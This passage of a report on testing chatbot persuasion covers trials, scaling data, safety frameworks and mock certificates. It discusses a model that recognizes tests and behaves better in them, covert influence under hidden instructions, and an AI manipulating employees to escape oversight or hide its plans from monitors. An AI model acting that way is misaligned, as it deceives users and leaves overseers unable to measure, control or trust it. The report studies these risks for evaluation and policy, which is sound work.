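If the effects were symmetric, people who switched the algorithm off would have moved about 0.12 SD in the liberal direction. The p-value for that group implies a standard error of about 0.023 SD. The data therefore exclude a liberal shift of more than about 0.03 SD, so imprecision alone doesn't explain the asymmetry.

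Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and some of them began to follow those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these posts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off. But the researchers could not assign people's original feeds at random. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from other users in personality, for instance in how much they wanted to control what they saw. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry.

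The result also shows a limit of the formula for effects that build up week by week. The formula implies that adding a treatment for seven weeks and removing it for seven weeks produce equal and opposite differences, but on X they did not. For long-standing users, apparently neither seven more weeks with the algorithm nor seven weeks without it had any effect.

The easiest experiment for a company with many users is to recruit some of them and switch a feature off for half. If the feature has already changed their opinions or habits, both groups will keep the change and the trial will measure an effect near zero. A chatbot has no list of followed accounts, but it may store memories of a user's views, and the user may have come to trust it. Either could prolong the feature's influence after the company switches it off.

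Researchers can avoid this by giving the system to people who have never used it. The basic-income experiment came close, because its participants had used the platform for only four weeks when the hidden instruction began. People who have never used a popular product become harder to find every year, and they may have avoided it for reasons that also affect how they react to it.

### Independence by permission

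According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence. Wagner, who spent more than 500 hours observing the project and interviewed 41 people, told Hendrix that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy. But Wagner calls the arrangement "independence by permission" and does not recommend it as a model.

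The academics had real protections. They took no money from Meta, they had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Meta paid for the research, however, and kept control of several things that came earlier:

- It did not let the academics invent new kinds of changes to the feed, so they could test only changes that Meta was willing to make.
- It kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it.
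- It told one team that it could not have data on who was connected to whom. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that such data could have been used. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.
- It suggested finishing first the experiments that its own researchers expected to show the smallest effects. These were also the quickest to analyse, so the suggestion may have been innocent.

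Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outsiders who don't know how a system works may not know what to ask. Preregistration does not help, because researchers can preregister only the tests that they have thought of and the company has allowed.

### What is different about a chatbot

Outsiders can record a good deal of what a feed does. Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each feed setting, so they could compare what the same person would have seen with and without the algorithm. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organizations.

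This comparison is possible because the posts exist whichever feed a person gets. A chatbot, however, writes its text in response to the user. Researchers can send a person's first question to two versions and compare the replies, but the person's next message depends on the reply they received. From then on, researchers can only guess at or simulate the conversation the person would have had with the other version.

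Posts on a platform are also shared, so one judgement can cover many copies. In 2020, software applied the verdicts of Meta's fact-checkers to about 180 million pieces of content. A chatbot's replies are mostly new, so a person or another model has to judge each one separately. The replies are also private, so journalists and political opponents do not see what a chatbot tells one user about a ballot measure, whereas they can see and answer a misleading post that spreads on Facebook.

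Chatbots are easier to study than social media platforms in one respect, because researchers can build their own. A chatbot needs no other users, so Velez and colleagues could build a realistic one from existing models. Researchers cannot build their own Facebook, because people use it to see posts from friends who are already there.

### Three ways to run an independent trial

Researchers who want to test a chatbot's influence can work with the company, change the product on participants' own computers, or build a product themselves. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used the second method on X. They rearranged the feeds of 1,256 Americans in real time during the 2024 election campaign, without X's cooperation (The Decoder, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*). They moved posts hostile to the other party or to democracy up or down the feed, which changed how participants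 felt about the other party. Meta's experiments had found no such effect, but they had not singled out hostile posts.

| | Company partnership | Browser extension | Purpose-built platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 23,377 Facebook users (Nyhan and colleagues) | 1,256 X users (Piccardi and colleagues) | 3,160 voters (Velez and colleagues) |
| Who decides what to test | The researchers, within limits set by the company | The researchers | The researchers |
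| What they can record | Behaviour on the platform, through the company | Whatever appears in the browser | Every conversation |
| Is it the real product? | Yes | Yes, with changes on the screen | No |
| Main weakness | The company can refuse requests or alter the product | It misses use on phone apps | People may use and trust it differently |

A browser extension for a chatbot could save conversations, add a warning to some replies, or insert an extra instruction into the user's messages. It could not reveal the company's hidden instructions, and the company could change its website so that the extension stopped working.

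The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests a cheaper method: paying people to change a setting that the product already offers. For example, researchers could randomly assign users to turn a chatbot's memory on or off. But they cannot be sure people comply, and noncompliance makes an equivalence test easier to pass. On X, 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, but the researchers could check this directly only for the minority who ran the extension.

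A purpose-built platform gives researchers the most control, but its results apply to a commercial chatbot only if the two behave alike. Researchers could partly check this by sending both the same questions and comparing the replies, but they could not reproduce the memories that the commercial chatbot has stored about a user over several years.

None of the independent methods works before release, because outsiders have no product to change and no model to build on. A trial meant to inform the release decision therefore needs the company's cooperation. The experience with Meta suggests that, before anyone sees data, an agreement with the company should specify which versions and instructions the researchers may test, who holds the conversation logs, how the company will report changes to the system, and that the researchers may publish whatever they find.

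## Whether a result carries over to more capable systems

By the time a trial has results, the developer may want to release a newer version of the system. The old result covers the new version only if the new version influences people no more than the old one did. Persuasion experiments on dozens of models show that this is risky to assume.

### What has to stay the same

A chatbot's influence on a subject depends on how many chances it gets to influence a user (exposure), how often it takes them (inclination), and how far each attempt moves the user. In the basic-income experiment, each person gave the assistant about 18 openings, it argued its side in one in fifteen of them, and each such conversation moved opinion by roughly 0.028 SD:

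18 × 1/15 × 0.028 ≈ 0.034 SD.

Suppose users talk to the next version more, it follows its hidden instruction more often, and it argues better. If each factor rises by a quarter, the total rises by 1.25³ ≈ 1.95, and the upper confidence bound goes from 0.064 to 0.125 SD. With a safety margin of 0.10 SD, the old version passes and the new one would fail. The old result leaves room for a rise of only 16% in each factor. (The calculation assumes that the effects of separate conversations add up, which nobody has confirmed.)

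A developer can measure exposure from usage logs soon after a release. The other two factors are harder to measure, and most of the research concerns how much a single conversation influences people.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest study of this question is the British experiment that Simon describes, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 76,977 participants (42,357 different people, since some took part more than once) talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

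| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 points | No consistent effect across all models |
| New version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
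| Information about the user | +0.4 points | – |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but they differ in their post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. That difference had a larger effect than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundred times as much computing power. A developer therefore can't assume that an update is harmless because the model is no bigger.

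For the third change in the table, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. According to their preprint, this raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. The method added only 0.6 points to commercial models. Anyone who downloads an open model could add such a selector, and a certificate for the original model would not cover the combined system.

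The most persuasive combinations moved people by 15.9 points and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16% for the average combination. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But if a trial measures only opinions, a new version that moves people as far as the old one could pass even if it tells them more falsehoods.

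### Differences between developers

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and lower university fees for illegal immigrants. In the November experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's view. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 16.7 percentage points more participants than a placebo did, compared with 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini 3 and 10.7 for Grok 4. Each estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points. An upper bound on Grok 4's effect would therefore have been far too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

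In August 2025, the chatbots persuaded 20.3% of people on the immigration question, while a campaign-style video persuaded 13.5%. The earlier finding that chatbots were only about as persuasive as campaign advertisements did not hold for these newer models.

Comparing scores across the two experiments may not show whether a company's next model is more persuasive. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 scored 11.7 in August and GPT-5 scored 14.5 in November, but Grok 4 took part in both experiments and its score fell from 12.7 to 10.7. A change in design may explain that drop, because the August chatbots had argued against a higher minimum wage with everyone, including people who already opposed it.

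Grok 4 can serve as a common reference. GPT-4.1 was 1.0 point below it and GPT-5 was 3.8 points above it, a gain of 4.8 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, with a standard error of about 2.5. This comparison assumes that the new design affected all the models equally. A developer can make such comparisons more reliable by including the previously certified version as an arm in every new trial.

### Information as the mechanism

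If researchers knew why AI persuades people, they could predict which changes to a model would make it more persuasive. The leading explanation is that AI supplies a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared an AI with human persuaders, both at full speed and when limited to roughly the speed and length of debaters' replies. At full speed, the AI beat randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite debaters by 4.6. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Some of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI. They made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect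 rose by only 1.0 point, which chance could explain. Under the speed and length limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with these coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, from −1.7 to 1.6).

Persuasion doesn't rise linearly with the number of claims. At 0.30 points per claim, cutting 25 claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, a future model that made 74 claims per conversation, double the current number, would gain about 2.6 points. A linear relationship would predict a gain of 11. The gain may be even smaller than 2.6 points because people have limited patience for reading.

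The explanation does help with some predictions. A faster model that searches the web and packs more facts into its replies will probably persuade people more in text, and one that answers briefly will persuade them less. It is less helpful in other cases:

- **Voice.** At a normal speaking pace of 150 words a minute, 294 words take about two minutes, so a spoken assistant should lose much of its advantage. But a pleasant voice might build trust, and these experiments used only text.
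- **Memory and long relationships.** The participants were strangers to the persuader, and text messages between friends can be unusually effective. A chatbot that has known someone for a year may need fewer facts.
- **Repeated conversations.** In a follow-up survey after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Nobody has tested whether further conversations would sustain it.

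Chen, Kalla and Le also found evidence against the explanation. They tested the instruction that had worked best in the British experiment, which was to rely on facts. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it made GPT-5 much less persuasive. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for the use of ten strategies. How much people's views shifted was strongly correlated with whether the chatbot urged them to act, and hardly at all with whether it cited sources and numbers. These correlations may not show what persuaded people, since a chatbot may urge action once a person already agrees. The result for GPT-5 doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the instruction at random.

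### Predicting the effect of a larger model

A developer might fit a line through the effects of past models and extend it to the next one. Ten models in the first British experiment suit this exercise because the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Let x be the logarithm (base 10) of the computing power used in training, in units of 10²¹ operations. The smallest model has x = 0.86 and an effect of 1.2 points, and the largest, Llama-3-405B, has x = 4.56 and an effect of 8.7. The ordinary least-squares line is

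effect = −0.5 + 2.2x,

so ten times as much computing power adds 2.2 points. (Hackenburg and colleagues get 1.8 for such models with a more elaborate method that includes a second experiment.)

A new model will not lie exactly on the line. The upper prediction bound for a model at x₀ is

predicted effect + t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here s is the typical distance of the models from the line (0.82 points), n is the number of models (10), x̄ is their average x (2.6), and the sum in the denominator is 11.0. The multiplier t is 1.86 instead of 1.645 because there are only 10 models. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own distance from the line, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x₀ is from the data.

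A model with ten times the computing power of Llama-3-405B has x₀ = 5.56. The line predicts 11.7 points, and the upper bound is

11.7 + 1.86 × 0.82 × √(1 + 0.1 + 0.80) ≈ 13.8 points.

We can check the method on commercial models from the third British experiment, using estimates of their computing power:

| Model | Computing power compared with Llama-3-405B | Predicted effect | Upper bound | Measured effect |
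|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | About the same | 9.5 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | About the same | 9.5 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6 times | 11.2 | 13.2 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13 times | 11.9 | 14.0 | 9.1 |

The newer GPT-4o was the only model to exceed its bound, and its prediction required no extrapolation. The two much larger models had smaller effects than predicted. The change of experiment is unlikely to explain this, because the August version of GPT-4o had nearly the same effect in the first experiment (8.4 points) as in the third.

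The bound failed because the formula includes only the scatter among models with the same post-training. It assumes that the next model will deviate from the line for the same reasons as the earlier ones, and by similar amounts. The formula also treats the ten models as independent observations, although seven are Qwen models and the other three are versions of Llama.

A change in how people use AI can mislead a forecast in the same way. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested single written messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth their size, and the researchers expected further increases in size to add little. They may be right about single messages, but in the later British study, a message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points,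 and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more than that. A prediction interval based on single messages, however carefully calculated, would have left out the effect of letting the model reply.

### When a model can recognize a test

Nobody can draw a similar line for a model's inclination to influence people, because there is hardly any data. Akbulut and colleagues point out that earlier persuasion experiments did not record how often models used manipulative tactics.

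A model's inclination to manipulate is also difficult to measure if the model can tell a test from real use. Participants in a trial may open new accounts, all raise the same subject and mention that someone is paying them. A capable model could notice these clues and behave differently. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because training on test-like conversations might have made the model careful only in those conversations.

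Suppose a model moves its users by 0.15 SD in ordinary use, but recognizes 80% of trial conversations as tests and influences nobody in them. The trial will measure an effect of about 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 SD. With a standard error of 0.018 SD, the upper bound is 0.06 SD, so the model passes if the margin is 0.10 SD, but the result shows only how it behaves when it is being tested.

Researchers can give the model fewer clues that it is in a trial by randomly assigning existing users to different versions of the product and asking them about their opinions outside the chat. They can also check whether another model can tell the trial conversations from ordinary ones. If it can, the tested model may be able to as well.

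Testing how persuasive the model is when instructed to persuade avoids part of this problem, but the instructions that work best for one model can work poorly for the next. In November 2025, GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people with a plain instruction to persuade and 11.0% with an instruction to use facts. The instruction to use facts had worked best in earlier research, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated GPT-5's effect by almost half. Developers should therefore try several instructions and also try training the model to persuade. Even then, a model that detects the test could persuade less than it can.

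Newer models can also refuse more often, which would make them safer than the old result suggests. So far they seldom refuse ordinary political persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le found no refusals in their first experiment and one in their second, though GPT-4o had refused more often when asked to argue truthfully for conspiracy theories. A developer can count refusals as protection when making a claim about default behaviour, but they only weakly support a claim that the model cannot persuade people, because someone may find a wording that the model accepts.

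### Releases that outpace trials

The basic-income experiment took twelve weeks. A developer who tested each model for that long would always be certifying old ones, though not every release replaces the previous one. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), its fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks (杨, *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了*, 2026). At that rate, about seven models would come out during a twelve-week trial. Earlier in the year, Google had taken 106 days to release four of its smaller Flash models (Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026), and the testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) described the company's releases as still accelerating.

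Even instant trials would have a statistical problem. Four models in seven weeks is about 30 a year. With tests at the 5% level and 80% power, a developer could expect these errors:

| | 4 tests a year | 30 tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| False certificates expected, if every version is exactly at the margin | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Chance of at least one false certificate | 19% | 79% |
| Harmless versions expected to fail, if every version is harmless | 0.8 | 6 |

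The first two rows describe the worst case. If only 3 of the 30 versions were at the margin and the rest were harmless, the developer could expect 0.15 false certificates a year. But a developer who makes small changes to a failed version and retests it until it passes will get more false certificates.

Keeping the chance of any false certificate below 5% over a year with 30 versions would require testing each version at a significance level of 0.17%, which takes about 2.3 times as many participants. For a yes/no vote with a margin of 1 point, that means 67,000 people per version instead of 29,000, or two million a year.

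That cost is easier to justify for harms that a company cannot undo by withdrawing a bad version.

### Keeping a result up to date

A developer could test only the most persuasive version and apply the result to the less persuasive ones. But the developer can't rely on size to identify that version, since the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Short persuasion experiments are a better guide. In November 2025, the four models ranked in the same order on both subjects, with Claude first and Grok last, though the immigration results were imprecise. However, these experiments test open arguments, so the ranking might not hold for hidden remarks. The next release may also be more persuasive than the tested version, in which case the result wouldn't apply to it.

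Another option is to multiply the upper bound by a safety factor. The bound on the covert effect is 0.064 SD, so it would stay within a margin of 0.10 SD for any factor up to 1.56. The newer GPT-4o was 1.37 times as persuasive as the older one, and a factor of that size would raise the bound to 0.088 SD. In the British study, the most persuasive combination was 1.69 times as persuasive as the average one, which would raise the bound to 0.108 SD and fail. These factors cover only the effect of each conversation. If a new version of the basic-income assistant used one in three of its opportunities to persuade, it would have five times as many persuasive conversations. An ordinary safety factor would not cover that increase, so a developer also has to check how often a new version tries to influence people.

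Retesting only after certain changes is more practical than fully testing every version. The developer would decide in advance which changes require a new trial, such as new post-training, a voice mode, a longer memory or different hidden instructions. A rule based on model size would have missed the GPT-4o update of March 2025. Quick checks on every version could also trigger a trial, for instance if the model makes more claims per conversation or uses more manipulative tactics with simulated users. Counting claims would probably have flagged the March 2025 update, because the new version made far more claims than the old one when told to use facts.

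These retests should compare each version with a fixed reference. If a developer instead let each new version be up to 1 point more persuasive than the last, the tenth could be 10 points more persuasive than the system in the original trial, even though every version had passed its test.

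## How trial results enter decisions to release a model

Large AI companies publish frameworks that explain how they decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. Most of the tests behind these decisions need no human participants. For example, a company can test whether a model can break into a computer by letting it try. Tests for manipulation are different because the result depends on how people react. Google DeepMind has used a randomized trial to help decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

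### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The company added a level for manipulation in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely than in a world without generative AI. The definition gives no figure for "substantially".

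The company also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, as a warning that a model might reach the level before the next assessment. The decision then works roughly as follows:

1. Staff test a new model before its first release to outsiders.
2. If they conclude that it has not reached a critical level, the company considers the risk acceptable.
3. If it has reached an alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the critical level.
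4. If it has reached the critical level, the company adds safeguards and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, before releasing it.

A reassuring trial can therefore mean that nobody has to write a safety case for manipulation.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one such trial. The company recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read flashcards. The trial tested both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro:

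| Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Each model against the flashcards | Significantly more effective on most measures |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 3 Pro against the alert threshold | Not near it |

The first two rows are significance tests, but the decision depends on the third row. The report's chapter on manipulation does not state the threshold, or whether staff compared it with the estimated effect or with an upper confidence bound, so readers have to trust the company's judgement that the effect was far enough below the threshold.

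The second row is weak evidence that the new model is no more manipulative than the old one. Suppose 421 people talked to each model, the largest number consistent with the published figures, and about half of them changed sides. The standard error of the difference would be 3.4 percentage points, so the upper bound would be 5.7 points above the estimate. If the new model really persuaded 5 percentage points more people than the old one, a significance test would fail to detect the difference about 70% of the time.

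The trial's strengths were that it included the previous model as a reference, covered the final version of Gemini 3 Pro, and told the model to manipulate people instead of waiting to see whether it would. Google DeepMind also treats a model as having reached a critical level if it cannot rule this out, so the company has to show that the model is below that level, as it would in an equivalence test. But outsiders could not check whether the trial showed this unless the company published the threshold and an upper bound on the effect.

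They would also need to know whether the threshold had changed. The framework allows the company to change an alert threshold if a model reaches it but experts consider the model far from the critical level. Something similar happened after an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind revised its framework to reflect real-world harm more closely, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold under the new version. The revision may well have been an improvement, but if a company can change a threshold without publishing it, it can also loosen the threshold unnoticed.

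### What the threshold leaves out

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, both when told to persuade and when asked to help someone decide. This did not change the decision, because the critical level concerns misuse and Google DeepMind relies mainly on how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The company saw no sign that the extra tactics made the model more effective.

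Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and few of the replies were overtly harmful. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused to argue for plainly harmful positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried to persuade in 35% of such cases, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in less than 10%. The two tests used different prompts and ways of judging replies, so both results may be correct. Neither measured an effect on people, but if a model readily agrees to argue for something harmful, a manipulator does not have to get around its safeguards.

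In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels to its framework to cover harm that is significant but not severe. It set them for weapons and for risks from AI that escapes human control, but not for manipulation. A chatbot that shifted a few votes in a hundred might therefore do significant harm without reaching the only level that applies to manipulation. The company's other policies may cover such harm, but the framework would not require a safety case.

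Staff decide whether a later version needs a full assessment by looking at features such as its size, whether it handles sound or images, and its scores on general benchmarks. None of these measures persuasion directly. Staff may also run short versions of the risk tests, which would be a better check on an update that makes a model more persuasive without making it bigger.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has about 15 pages on manipulation, more than on either weapons or cyberattacks, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. The manipulation coverage includes independent testing. However, the chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation.

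In March 2026, King wrote that Google DeepMind would extend its human trials to sound, video, images and AI agents, and that it was exploring how to ethically test influence on deeply held personal beliefs.

### Other developers and the European code

Companies differ in how they treat manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it as a dangerous capability alongside weapons and cyberattacks, much as Google DeepMind does. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework but removed it in April 2025. It now addresses the risk through rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework covers only harms that are sudden or impossible to undo, among other criteria.

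Google DeepMind likewise argues that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so it does not recommend the most expensive protections against theft of a model that can manipulate people. This makes sense for opinions that change over years, but less so for an election, where even a slow shift can produce a result that nobody can reverse.

Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying that researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough. Its later studies of influence include the experiment on professionals and the analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Such studies can reveal a problem, but without a threshold, no particular result requires the company to delay a release.

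Companies without a threshold of their own may still have to assess manipulation for the European Union. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed it. Developers of the most capable models agree to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, if they sign the Code's safety chapter. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

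The Code does not require a randomized trial. Its examples of suitable tests include benchmarks, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, simulations, and studies of how access to AI changes what people can do. Developers must also consider evidence other than model tests, such as published research and past incidents, and keep monitoring the model after release. The tests must be reproducible, and their results must hold both within the test and outside it. A developer could therefore meet the requirement with simulated users if it could show that their reactions predict those of real people, but this is hard to show without a trial on people.

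The Code also requires developers to define measurable levels of risk and to leave a margin for uncertainty. This is close to requiring δ and an upper bound, but each developer proposes its own levels.

### Where trials fit in a safety case

A safety case breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Dassanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation attacks by misaligned AI*, propose a structure for a particular threat: an AI system used inside an AI company manipulates employees to escape their oversight. They offer three lines of argument, which call for different kinds of evidence:

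| Argument | Claim | What a trial on people could show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system cannot manipulate employees well enough to cause a disaster | How far it moves people when told to try | Whether it held back during the trial |
| Control | Safeguards would stop an attempt | Whether warnings or training make people harder to manipulate | Whether the system could evade monitoring |
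| Trustworthiness | The system would not try | Very little | How it was trained, and how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test |

Trials contribute most to the first argument, inability, which will become harder to make as models become more persuasive. A company that can no longer make it has to rely on control or trustworthiness. A trial can still help with control by measuring whether a safeguard, such as the labels Smith and colleagues tested, weakens a chatbot's influence. But those labels relied on the chatbot's own plan for each reply, and a system that deceives its overseers might hide its plan.

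An average effect is also weak evidence about this threat, because the system may need to persuade only one employee. Suppose 20 employees could each switch off an important safeguard, and the system has an independent 2% chance of persuading each of them. The chance that it persuades at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%. To keep that chance below 5%, the system's success rate would have to be below about 0.26% per person. By the rule of three, a trial could establish this only if the system failed to persuade any of about 1,200 participants, and those participants were no harder to persuade than the employees.

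### A mock certificate

A developer could present a trial's result as a certificate for one named use, though nobody has issued such a certificate. The following example uses the basic-income experiment by Velez and colleagues, with invented margins.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | The researchers' chatbot platform, running DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Use | General assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of a basic income, at most once per conversation |
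| Population | Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who accepted an e-mailed invitation and were paid to use the platform |
| Duration | Eight weeks, ending on 28 September 2026 |
| Outcome | Three-question index of support for a basic income |
| Comparison | The same assistant without the hidden instruction |
| Margin | 0.10 SD |
| Upper bound | 0.064 SD at 95% confidence (passed) |
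| Positive control | One overt conversation, which moved views by 0.36 SD |
| Failed test | Yes/no vote on $1,500 a month: upper bound 3.2 points, margin 1 point |
| Main doubt | The first test would also fail if the consent form had removed more than 36% of the effect |
| Exclusions | Minors, people in a mental health crisis, other subjects, more forceful instructions, the weeks around an election, and effects on people who never used the assistant |
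| Expiry | 23 November 2026, or earlier if anyone changes the models, the instructions or the home page |

The certificate was valid only for as long as the trial lasted, so it has expired. It must list both the passed test and the failed one, because reporting only the index would omit the possible effect on votes.

The certificate would help a regulator judge how much damage a hidden instruction could do, but it would not support a company's advertising claim that its chatbot "does not manipulate", because the chatbot in this trial was trying to influence people, even though its effect was probably small.

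### Do certificates do more good than harm?

The best argument for certificates is that a blank entry is easy to notice. If Google DeepMind had filled in this form for Gemini 3 Pro using its published chapter on manipulation, it could have named the system, the population and the comparison, but not the margin. A regulator would then know to ask for the margin. Outside researchers could repeat a trial described this precisely and contradict its result. The entries would also require a company to run a new trial if it changed its home page to bring up politics more often, even if it had not changed the model.

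The main danger is that people will forget the exclusions. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that AI companies already compress the evidence from their tests into scorecards, statements about thresholds and short summaries, and that the form of these documents affects what a reader can check. Journalists and advertisers could likewise quote only the word "passed" from a certificate, and a parent might then assume that the certificate covers children.

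A certificate that a model does not manipulate people could also make users easier to influence. Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning about manipulation made people harder to persuade, so an official-looking reassurance might do the opposite. Companies would have a reason to seek certificates for harmless uses and hope the good impression carried over to riskier ones.

These dangers come mostly from showing certificates to the public. A regulator has the time and expertise to read the exclusions, and can refuse a certificate whose named use is much narrower than the actual use. A sensible first step would be to require certificates in applications to regulators and publish them in full, but forbid companies to use them in advertising. If a company later wanted to show a certificate to its users, researchers could first show it to a random half of the participants in a trial, and measure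 whether it made them easier to persuade and whether they could tell which uses the certificate does not cover.
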